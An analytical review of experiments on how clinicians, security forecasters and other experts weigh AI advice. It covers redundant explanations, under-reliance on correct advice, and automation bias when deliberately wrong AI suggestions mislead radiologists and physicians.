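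The result on the hardest case resembles one in Kalyuga's review, from an experiment in which Lee, Plass and Homer taught schoolchildren about gases with a computer simulation. When the simulation dealt with two quantities at a time, pictures, such as burners to represent temperature, helped children who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When it dealt with three, the pictures helped both groups. Experts may need the same help as beginners when a case is hard enough.

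The accuracy measure also limits the conclusions. Physicians stated whether they agreed with the proposed diagnosis, and because it was always right, Gaube and colleagues scored agreement as accurate. An arrow could raise the score by helping a physician see the abnormality, or just by making the diagnosis look better supported. The internal and emergency physicians rated advice with arrows as slightly better, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.011), but they were no more confident in their own diagnoses. If the arrows only persuaded them, the result would fit the reassurance view just as well. Gaube and colleagues gave only correct advice because they wanted to test an ideal case, and because a few errors among eight cases might have convinced participants that the adviser was incompetent.

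### Insulin doses

A dose decision is easier to score than agreement with a diagnosis, because a clinician's dose can be closer to the right one or further from it. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a system at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai that recommends insulin doses for inpatients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanation lists the ten factors that contributed most to the recommendation, such as recent blood glucose readings and earlier injections. A panel of doctors helped the developers rule out explanations that contradicted clinical knowledge.

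Four junior clinicians (one to three years of experience) and four senior clinicians (roughly four to six) chose doses for the same 40 patients three times, first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and the explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with doses that three endocrinologists had agreed on.

| All eight clinicians | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
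|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Error fell significantly from no AI to the dose with an explanation (p < 0.01), but not from no AI to the dose alone or from the dose alone to the dose with an explanation, so the data do not show that the explanation added anything to the dose. Juniors became significantly more accurate, while seniors barely changed. He and colleagues think this is because the model had learned from experts' doses and the explanations followed the reasoning of senior clinicians. In terms of cognitive load theory, the explanations were redundant for seniors. They did not make seniors less accurate, but they made them more confident, which is a doubtful benefit when accuracy stays the same.

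The comparison is weak evidence because each group had only four people, so one unusually careful or careless clinician could produce the difference. The juniors and seniors were also separated by only a few years of experience. Everyone saw the same patients in every round, and the rounds came in the same order, so some of the improvement may come from seeing a case for the third time. Juniors may have had more to gain from this repetition.

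### Where the comparison with teaching breaks down

Teachers normally give students correct material, whereas an AI system may explain a wrong answer. Teachers who do use wrong examples can choose when to show them, and *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* reports that novices learn better when they see correct examples first. The developers of an AI system can't arrange this order because they don't know in advance which of its answers will be wrong. Beginners also benefit from guidance because they lack a schema for the subject, and that same lack makes it hard for them to notice when the guidance is mistaken.

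He and colleagues tested one version of this problem by replacing the AI's explanations in 10 cases with faulty ones, made by shuffling the factors and their contributions. They kept the recommended doses the same and did not tell the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, and junior clinicians were affected most. But the score combined accuracy with confidence, so clinicians could lose points by becoming less confident, even without changing the dose.

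*Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making* (Glick, Clayton and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 41 dental students judged from X-rays whether five teeth had lost bone between their roots. About half of them also saw a copy of each X-ray on which an image classifier had coloured the suspected areas. The classifier was right about four of the teeth, and on those the coloured images made no significant difference to the novices' judgements. On the fifth it marked bone loss that experienced periodontists had ruled out, and students who saw the mark were more likely to report bone loss than students who didn't (p < 0.05). That result rests on a single tooth, and the specialists did not always agree on such X-rays. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answer without the colouring, so it can't show that the colouring, rather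 than the answer, influenced the students.

The theory is also about learning, whereas experiments on AI advice measure single decisions. In a teaching experiment, students study with or without guidance and then take a test on their own. Worked examples can lower advanced students' scores on that test, partly because studying a solution takes the place of practice. A radiologist deciding about one X-ray is not trying to learn from it, and Gaube and colleagues measured radiologists' accuracy while the arrow was still on the screen. Neither their experiment nor the insulin study tested whether explanations changed how well people later performed without help. Someone who uses an AI system every day for years may well learn from it, or miss out on the practice it replaces, but these experiments can't show which.

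Experts may also be able to ignore an explanation easily. Kalyuga expects redundant guidance to do harm especially when advanced learners can't avoid processing it. A student who must study a text before a test can't easily skip it, but an arrow takes only a moment to look at, and clinicians using the insulin system see the explanation only if they click a button. In the doctoral thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reviewed earlier research and found that experts often don't engage with explanations because they find them frustrating and unhelpful. An expert who skips an explanation loses any benefit it had but also avoids the effort of processing it.

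Clinicians differ in how they respond to explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated how far a pregnancy had advanced, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with an explanation as well. Adding the explanation did not significantly change how much they relied on the model. Those who said the explanations were helpful shifted their confidence ratings toward both ends of the scale, while the others' ratings changed little.

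Cognitive load theory itself gives a reason to expect experts to cope with redundant explanations. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of cognitive load in AI-assisted work, points out that schemas free working memory, so experts should have more room to absorb unnecessary demands. If so, a redundant explanation should cause trouble mainly when an expert's working memory is already nearly full, as during a busy shift or on a difficult case. But on difficult cases, radiologists seemed to benefit from arrows. Because the theory allows for both harm and help, it is hard to test with accuracy alone.

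Finally, the advanced learners in the teaching experiments were not experts in the way an experienced radiologist is. Many had trained for a few weeks or were older students. Kalyuga defines expertise narrowly, as fluency in one class of task, so even a preschool child could be an expert at folding paper. Kalyuga adds that professional experts are usually fluent in the routine tasks of their field too, so the theory may apply to radiologists reading ordinary X-rays. It is less clear whether the theory applies to unusual X-rays, for which even a specialist may have no ready-made schema.

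### Whether explanations make experts worse

An experiment would show a full reversal with AI advice only if experts decided less accurately with an explanation than with the same advice alone. It would also have to measure cognitive load to show that load was the cause. An alternative account in Tetzlaff and colleagues' meta-analysis is that heavy support reduces advanced learners' sense of autonomy, and so their motivation. A doctor who resents having her own subject explained to her might do worse for that reason, even if her working memory isn't overloaded.

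Neither the X-ray experiment nor the insulin study meets these conditions, since neither found that explanations made the more experienced group less accurate and neither measured cognitive load. Gaube and colleagues suggest recording reading times in future work. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin experiments gained least when the advice came with written reasoning, but the difference could be due to chance.

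Two other studies measured mental burden and compared people by expertise, but neither compared advice with an explanation to advice without one. *Precision Proactivity* found that professionals' work was worse when either extraneous or intrinsic load was higher. Using more AI-generated content was associated with better work, and the association was stronger among less experienced professionals (p = 0.015), which fits the idea that novices gain more from help. But the association between intrinsic load and worse work did not vary significantly with experience (p = 0.930), although experts' stored schemas should make difficult material easier for them to handle.

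*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* comes closer to testing the proposed cause of harm, because it measured the effort of reconciling AI advice with one's own view. The experiment compared an ordinary AI adviser with one that could abstain from giving advice. Abstention reduced this effort among people who rated their financial expertise highly (an effect of −0.518, with a confidence interval from −0.966 to −0.069) and made almost no difference to everyone else. People who reported more effort were also less likely to accept the advice. As the theory holds, people who believe they know a subject seem to find reconciling advice a burden. But self-rated expertise may not match actual expertise, and people who accept less advice may make better or worse decisions.

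The evidence that explanations help novices is therefore stronger than the evidence that they get in experts' way, at least when the AI is right. If explanations merely fail to help experts, a button that opens them on request is enough, but if they do harm, the system needs a way to identify experts and withhold explanations from them. Kalyuga and Sweller built an algebra tutor for high school students that adjusted its guidance to their skill. It briefly showed an equation and asked for the first step towards a solution, then gave less guidance to students who skipped straight to a late step. Students who used it learned more than students whose lessons weren't adapted to their level, with an effect size of 0.46. A similar test for doctors would be harder to build, because many diagnoses have no fixed sequence of steps to skip.

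## The view that experts discount AI advice they should take

On this view, the usual problem is that experts trust their own judgment too much and give AI advice too little weight, so they miss corrections that a less knowledgeable person would have accepted. An explanation can't help an expert who ignores the advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

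This view requires evidence that experts give AI advice less weight than it deserves. Showing that they give it less weight than novices do is not enough, because an expert's own opinion is worth more than a novice's.

### How much weight advice deserves

Researchers measure discounting with the weight of advice, the fraction of the way that a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice. Most people discount what others tell them. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) puts the average weight in earlier experiments at 30–35%, although a person who gets advice from one randomly chosen individual should generally give it 50%, because averaging two equally good guesses partly cancels their errors.

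If one guess is usually better than the other, it deserves more weight. Suppose that a person and an AI both estimate some quantity, that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. If the person gives the advice a weight of *w*, the variance of the final estimate, which is its average squared error, is

variance = (1 − *w*)² × person's variance + *w*² × AI's variance

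A low *w* keeps most of the person's own error, and a high *w* takes on most of the AI's. The variance is smallest at

best weight = person's variance / (person's variance + AI's variance)

If an AI has a typical error of 10, its variance is 100. A person with a typical error of 30 has a variance of 900 and should give the AI's advice a weight of 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.9. A person with a typical error of 10 should give it a weight of 0.5. The table adds a person more accurate than the AI and shows how each person would do if they gave the advice the usual weight of 0.3.

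| Person's typical error alone | Best weight on the advice | Error at the best weight | Error at a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 9.5 | 21.2 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.6 |

With a weight of 0.3, the least accurate person loses a great deal of accuracy compared with using their best weight, and the other two lose very little. For the most accurate person, 0.3 is slightly too high. Experts may therefore be right to give AI advice less weight than novices do. A low weight is a mistake only when it is below the best weight for that person.

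The figures change if the person and the AI tend to make the same errors, which can happen when some cases are hard for everyone. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the person with a typical error of 5 should ignore the AI, and the person with a typical error of 30 should adopt its answer outright.

Similar reasoning applies to yes-or-no questions. If a radiologist is right about 95% of scans and an AI is right about 80%, again with independent errors, the AI is right only about 17% of the time when they disagree, so she should normally overrule it. A researcher would still record under-reliance each time she overruled the AI and it turned out to be right. She would be wrong to overrule it, however, on scans where she had little idea of the answer herself.

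### Security professionals and lay forecasters

Logg and colleagues first tested lay people, who were quite willing to take advice from algorithms. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. Those who believed the estimate came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45 in their second guess, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people. The researchers found the same preference when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one person would find another attractive. They also asked 119 academics to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected the opposite.

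Logg and colleagues then compared 301 lay people with 70 professionals who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. Everyone guessed the man's weight and estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European Union country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. Lay people again gave more weight to the algorithm than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30% that is usual in such experiments. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the lay people were more accurate when it came from the algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting the advice made the professionals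 less accurate.

The professionals clearly took less advice, but it is less certain whether this made their forecasts worse. The researchers scored forecasts by squared error, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Brexit and 1.55 on the sanctions. It had given the sanctions a 12% probability, and they came two days before the deadline. Its average score was 0.68, worse than the 0.50 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. Moving towards such advice could still help people whose own forecasts were worse, but three events are too few to show how much weight it deserved. The participants also had no figures for the algorithm's accuracy, so they couldn't have worked out the best weight.

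The professionals were also older than the lay group, with an average age of 46 compared with 39, and 67 of the 70 were men, while about half the lay group were women. The professionals discounted human advice as well, so the result doesn't show that experts have a special dislike of machines. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which attorneys gave less weight to advice about verdicts than law students did.

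A follow-up experiment provides a cleaner test of discounting, although it did not compare experts with novices. The researchers told some participants that their advice came from one person, chosen at random from 314, and told others that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. If those estimates were independent and unbiased, their average would have 1/314 of the variance of a single guess, so the best weight to put on it would be 314/315. Participants gave it a weight of 0.34. They gave the single person's advice about 0.25, when the best weight was 0.5. People can therefore rely more on an algorithm than on another person and still rely on it far too little.

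*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a later monograph on intelligence and military personnel for the US National Intelligence University, found that people who rated themselves as experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. But experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's recommendations came with more explanation. Letting them choose how much explanation to see also made them more accurate, whichever level they picked, and made them dislike the AI less.

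Kahn and colleagues found no sign that training produces excessive doubt. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify a military target, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them revise their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public in nine countries. But the cadets were students rather than experienced officers, and they volunteered for a small amount of course credit. They also took part in May 2025, after the public survey had ended, so greater familiarity with AI could explain some of the difference.

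### Radiologists who disliked the AI label

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how physicians respond to the source of advice by changing only its label. The 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays, six with a correct diagnosis and two with a wrong one. Human experts wrote all the advice, but it was labelled as coming from an AI system for half the physicians and from an experienced radiologist for the other half.

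Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher when they thought a human had given it (p = 0.001). The other physicians rated it 0.22 points higher, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.165). Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed an aversion to AI. But the gap between the groups is 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22 by a rough calculation from the published figures. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists marked AI advice down, but not whether they did so more than other physicians.

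The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of either group's diagnoses. Wrong advice misled both groups, whatever its label. Radiologists did 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. Of the two X-rays that came with wrong advice, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both.

The radiologists' poor opinion of the AI did not protect them from its errors, and there is no sign that it made them reject more of its good advice. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists really thought. The experiment can't show how much the physicians discounted the advice, because they saw it along with the X-ray and never recorded a first opinion. There was also no group without advice, so the physicians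 might have made some of the wrong diagnoses anyway.

### Meeting the errors early or late

Experts can recognise more of an AI's errors than novices can, so they may have more reason to remember them. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, studied this with photographs of insects, spiders and other arthropods. Their experienced participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. Their novices were students, mostly in computing, who knew little or nothing about the subject. Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs, each with a label and a heatmap presented as the output of an image classifier. An entomologist had drawn the heatmaps, and only 19 of the labels were right. Half the participants saw all the right labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. All participants rated their trust in the system from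 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

The analysis covered 111 people. The order of the right and wrong labels made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the system throughout and overestimated its accuracy, but it made a large difference to the experienced participants. Those who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it once the errors appeared, as 21 of the 28 said afterwards. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust and raised it only slightly, even though the last 19 labels were all correct. Only 8 of these 27 said that their trust had gone up, and 11 said they had never trusted the system. One of them noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

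This looks like the beginning of under-reliance, although Nourani and colleagues measured trust, and no decision depended on whether participants accepted a label. The system was wrong more than half the time, and an expert who had just seen 21 errors had good grounds to doubt the next answer. Those doubts became a mistake only later, as the run of right answers grew longer. The novices made the larger mistake by trusting the system despite its error rate.

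### Quiz matches and brain scans

Two studies published in 2026 counted how often people rejected right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, held quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and chose their own AI teammates. The 16 AI systems ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were well behind the best models by 2026. For some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

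The teams failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have corrected them, and gave up a right answer for a wrong AI answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Their first answers were right on 42.8% of the questions, and at least one AI could have corrected them on about another 38%. These figures imply roughly 15 missed corrections and 7 lost answers per 1,000 questions, so under-reliance caused about twice as many errors as over-reliance, but both were rare. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for someone who always knew which of the two AIs to pick.

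This is better evidence that experts can use AI advice well than that they discount it. The experts did much worse when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, failing to switch to the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Such cases must have been rare, since all the missed corrections came to only about 15 per 1,000 questions. They are also hard to call irrational, because it is usually sensible to keep an answer that two out of three parties share. Gor and colleagues found that one of the strongest teams under-relied on the AI and one of the weakest over-relied. They suggest that expertise makes people too sure of their first answer, but nine teams are too few to establish a trend.

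The other study has a stronger finding. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants from 10 countries to decide from head scans whether 50 patients had bleeding inside the skull. Each participant reviewed the scans in three sessions, once without AI, once with its prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of the cases. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the results in 2026. According to a summary of that article in Yesil (2026), *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, the participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised physicians and trainees.

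Ignoring correct advice harmed diagnostic performance more than following wrong advice. The marks reduced under-reliance and improved accuracy, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. When the advice was correct and marked, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28).

The share of errors caused by under-reliance depends partly on how often the AI is right. If an AI is right about 40 of 50 scans, a doctor has 40 chances to reject right advice and only 10 to follow wrong advice. If she rejected 10% of the right advice and followed 30% of the wrong advice, she would get four cases wrong through under-reliance and three through over-reliance, even though she was three times as likely to follow wrong advice as to reject right advice. A finding that under-reliance causes more errors is a good reason to worry about it when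 the AI is usually right, but it doesn't mean that doctors are more inclined to doubt the AI than to believe it.

It also doesn't show that the problem is specific to experts, since Yesil reports that both the radiologists and the novices relied on the advice poorly. People tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. By the reasoning behind the best weight, advice should count most in those cases, so this finding is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that doctors discount advice by mistake.

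*Calibrating Reliance* found the same imbalance in simulations with more than 300 medical professionals on six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans and heart recordings. AI advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points on average, and rejecting the advice was both more common and more harmful than over-relying on it. Participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more willing to reject its advice.

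### Why experts might discount advice

Overconfidence is the explanation that best fits the results for Logg and colleagues' security professionals. People who overestimate their own accuracy will give too little weight to any adviser, human or machine. By the formula, someone whose typical error is 30 but who believes it is 10 will give the AI a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.9. In another of the team's experiments, lay people also favored their own judgment over other people's. When they chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm to another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves. They chose before seeing the information for the task or making any estimate.

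Overconfidence explains the brain-scan result less well. Overconfident doctors would be expected to reject advice when they feel sure, but people in that study rejected correct advice when they felt unsure. Some may have assumed that a scan they found hard was also hard for the AI, which would be reasonable if they and the AI tended to make the same errors, but nobody has tested this.

Professional identity may also explain why experts discount AI advice, since a specialist may not like a machine doing her job. Researchers in the 2021 X-ray experiment measured how strongly physicians identified with their profession, and radiologists' lower ratings of AI advice remained after controlling for this and other personal differences. Radiologists who identified more strongly with their profession were also more accurate (p = 0.042), so there is little support for the idea that professional pride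 leads doctors to make bad decisions. Hood found that professionals disliked the AI less when they could choose how much explanation to see, which suggests that control may matter to them more than status.

Responsibility can't explain the security professionals' behaviour, because all they stood to lose was a better chance in a raffle for an iPad. In real work, it could make people either more or less likely to follow AI advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people who must answer for their decisions often try harder and decide better, but that trying to anticipate what someone else wants can make decisions worse. A doctor might overrule an AI because she will have to defend the diagnosis herself. She might also follow it to protect herself from a lawsuit. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with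 AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

The explanation with the clearest experimental support is that people remember an algorithm's errors, although much of that support comes from people without special expertise. Logg and colleagues describe work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even when it was more accurate than they were, but forgave their own mistakes more easily. The arthropod experiment suggests that people who know the subject are more prone to this reaction because they notice more of the mistakes. The security professionals saw no errors during the experiment, so this can't explain the low weights they gave the advice unless they remembered bad forecasts from their jobs.

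Remembering an AI's errors can also be a good way to decide how much to rely on it. In the quiz tournaments, a team could mute an AI teammate to stop it answering certain questions on its own. One team muted its AI as soon as it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question about Christ. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and together the teams got 79% of the gain possible for someone who knew in advance when each AI would fail. Most muted too late, which is over-reliance. But 18% of the decisions came too early, by an average of almost 10 questions in a game of 20, and the only team that lost points by muting was a strong team.

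The weight an expert should give a remembered AI error also depends on how long ago it happened. If the AI's typical error falls from 30 to 10, an expert whose own typical error is 10 should raise the weight she gives its advice from 0.1 to 0.5. She can discover the improvement only if she keeps checking the AI's answers after she has stopped trusting them.

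## The view that expertise gives little protection against wrong advice

In the 2021 X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they still made many more mistakes when the advice was wrong. People who hold the fourth view regard this as typical. They accept that a professional knows enough to spot a wrong answer, but doubt that she will use that knowledge once she sees the answer. Medical researchers call the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems "automation bias".

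Taken literally, the view means that wrong advice reduces experts' accuracy about as much as novices'. The evidence is much stronger for the milder claim that it reduces experts' accuracy enough to put patients at risk.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

The best-known evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale doctors use to classify breast images and decide what to do next. A system that the radiologists believed was a new AI product suggested a category for each image and could display a heatmap. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

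| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, correctly read only about 5.5 of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists correctly read about 2.4. The three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so experience made a difference mainly when the AI was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to go along with a category that was too high, which can send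 a healthy woman for tests she doesn't need.

The radiologists never read the same mammograms without AI, so the differences in the table include help from right suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones. For example, if a very experienced radiologist would have got 65% right alone, wrong suggestions lowered her accuracy by about 20 points and right ones raised it by about 17. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

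### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA*, measured the harm against a baseline without AI. The researchers showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Hospital physicians make these diagnoses routinely but are not specialists in reading X-rays. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

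Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The table shows the change in clinicians' accuracy from baseline, in percentage points, using figures from Healthcare Dive.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.0 |

Without explanations, the harm from the biased model was about four times as large as the benefit from the standard model. Explanations reduced the harm by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

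This result casts doubt on the view that professionals check explanations, because these explanations exposed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Like Fok and Weld's heatmap that marked something outside the lung, this highlighting gave the clinicians a reason to doubt the diagnosis, but it mostly didn't help them. They may not have looked closely, or they may have noticed the odd highlighting without realising that it undermined the prediction.

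General practitioners assessing skin lesions did even worse in a pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*. When a fictitious AI gave them wrong information, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29, while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Their accuracy had much more room to fall than that of the physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin experiments, because they diagnosed everyday lesions correctly 73.6% of the time before seeing the AI's answer.

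In a 2020 *Nature Medicine* study, Tschandl and colleagues gave clinicians both good and faulty AI support for diagnosing skin images. With good support, clinicians were more accurate than either clinicians or AI alone, according to *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*. *Man, Machine, or Both?* reports that less experienced clinicians gained the most. Faulty support misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

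### Patient outcomes that contradict the AI

Participants in most of these experiments never learned which suggestions were wrong. In practice, doctors sometimes find out by seeing whether their patients recover, and this might teach them to distrust a faulty system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments.

Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 of them "highly sensitive" to a new drug and 30 "lowly sensitive". For each one, the physician decided whether to give the drug, and the screen immediately showed whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

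The labels were wrong because the drug had the same effect on everyone. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect.

| | Highly sensitive | Lowly sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
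| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments, and by the end they believed that the drug worked better for the highly sensitive patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

The feedback was accurate, but the physicians' own choices affected what they saw. The averages for the first experiment imply that a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 others. She would then have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. The second group had fewer recoveries because she had withheld an effective drug from more of its patients, but the difference would seem to confirm the labels. To discover the mistake, she had to compare only the patients who had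 received the drug, about 70% of whom recovered whatever their label.

In the second experiment, about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group, so comparing total recoveries would have shown that the labels did not predict recovery. But a typical physician treated about 23 patients labelled highly sensitive and 11 others, and saw about 16 of the first group and 8 of the second recover. If she judged by the successes she remembered, the drug would have seemed effective and the labels accurate. The evidence against the drug was that about 18 of the 25 or so patients she left untreated also recovered.

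Vinas and colleagues call this mistake an illusion of causality. It is most common when people often use a treatment and patients often recover. In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more of the low-sensitivity patients also rated it as more effective for them (correlations of 0.40 and 0.57).

The physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, their training had taught them to follow established classifications unless they had a strong reason not to, and nobody had told them whether the system was validated or experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully separate sensible deference from bias, but argue that the physicians' ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they saw.

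The reply is stronger for the drug than for the labels. In the second experiment, a physician who compared all her treated patients with all her untreated ones would have found an effect close to zero, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points, which was enough evidence to reject ratings of 47 and 68. The evidence that the two groups responded equally was weaker. In the first experiment, chance alone could easily have produced a 14-point difference between the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups, so someone who trusted the AI at first had less reason to stop trusting it.

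The experiments also tested general medical training more than expertise in a task, because the researchers invented the disease and every physician was a novice at treating it. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern, so being a doctor did not seem to help people learn from the outcomes. A specialist who already knew how a disease usually progressed might have noticed much sooner that untreated patients were recovering.

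### How much experience helps

The obvious reply to this evidence is that the most experienced people usually lose less. Three more experiments support it.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the marks of a commercial AI system. The system had wrongly marked harmless structures on half of the scans. Without the marks, each experience group rated 60–63% of these structures as certainly not an aneurysm. With the marks, this share fell to 23% among residents with a year or less of experience in neuroradiology and 47% among board-certified radiologists, but stayed at 63% among the neuroradiologists. Residents recommended a follow-up scan for 21 of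 the false findings with AI, compared with 9 without it. With AI, they also found all the real aneurysms, compared with 69% without it.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong and 77.3% when it was right. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast radiology, did so in 89.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong and 90.7% when it was right. The cases were written descriptions, so the residents didn't interpret any images. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, which probably made them easy for a trained person to notice.

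AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues that used subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly moved the AI's category up or down by one step for 30% of them. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, the least experienced followed the altered category in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%.

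The table compares the loss in these experiments with the result for Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists. The measures differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Measure of harm | Least experienced | Most experienced | People in the most experienced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, 27 radiologists | Accuracy with right advice minus accuracy with wrong advice | 59.9 points | 36.8 points | 5 |
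| Mammograms, 6 radiologists | Altered categories followed | 41.7% | 30.0% | 2 |
| Brain scans, 9 radiologists | Fall in "certainly not an aneurysm" ratings after a false mark | 40.0 points | 0 points | 3 |
| Written breast cases, 20 residents | Accuracy with right advice minus accuracy with wrong advice | 32.0 points | 1.4 points | 10 |

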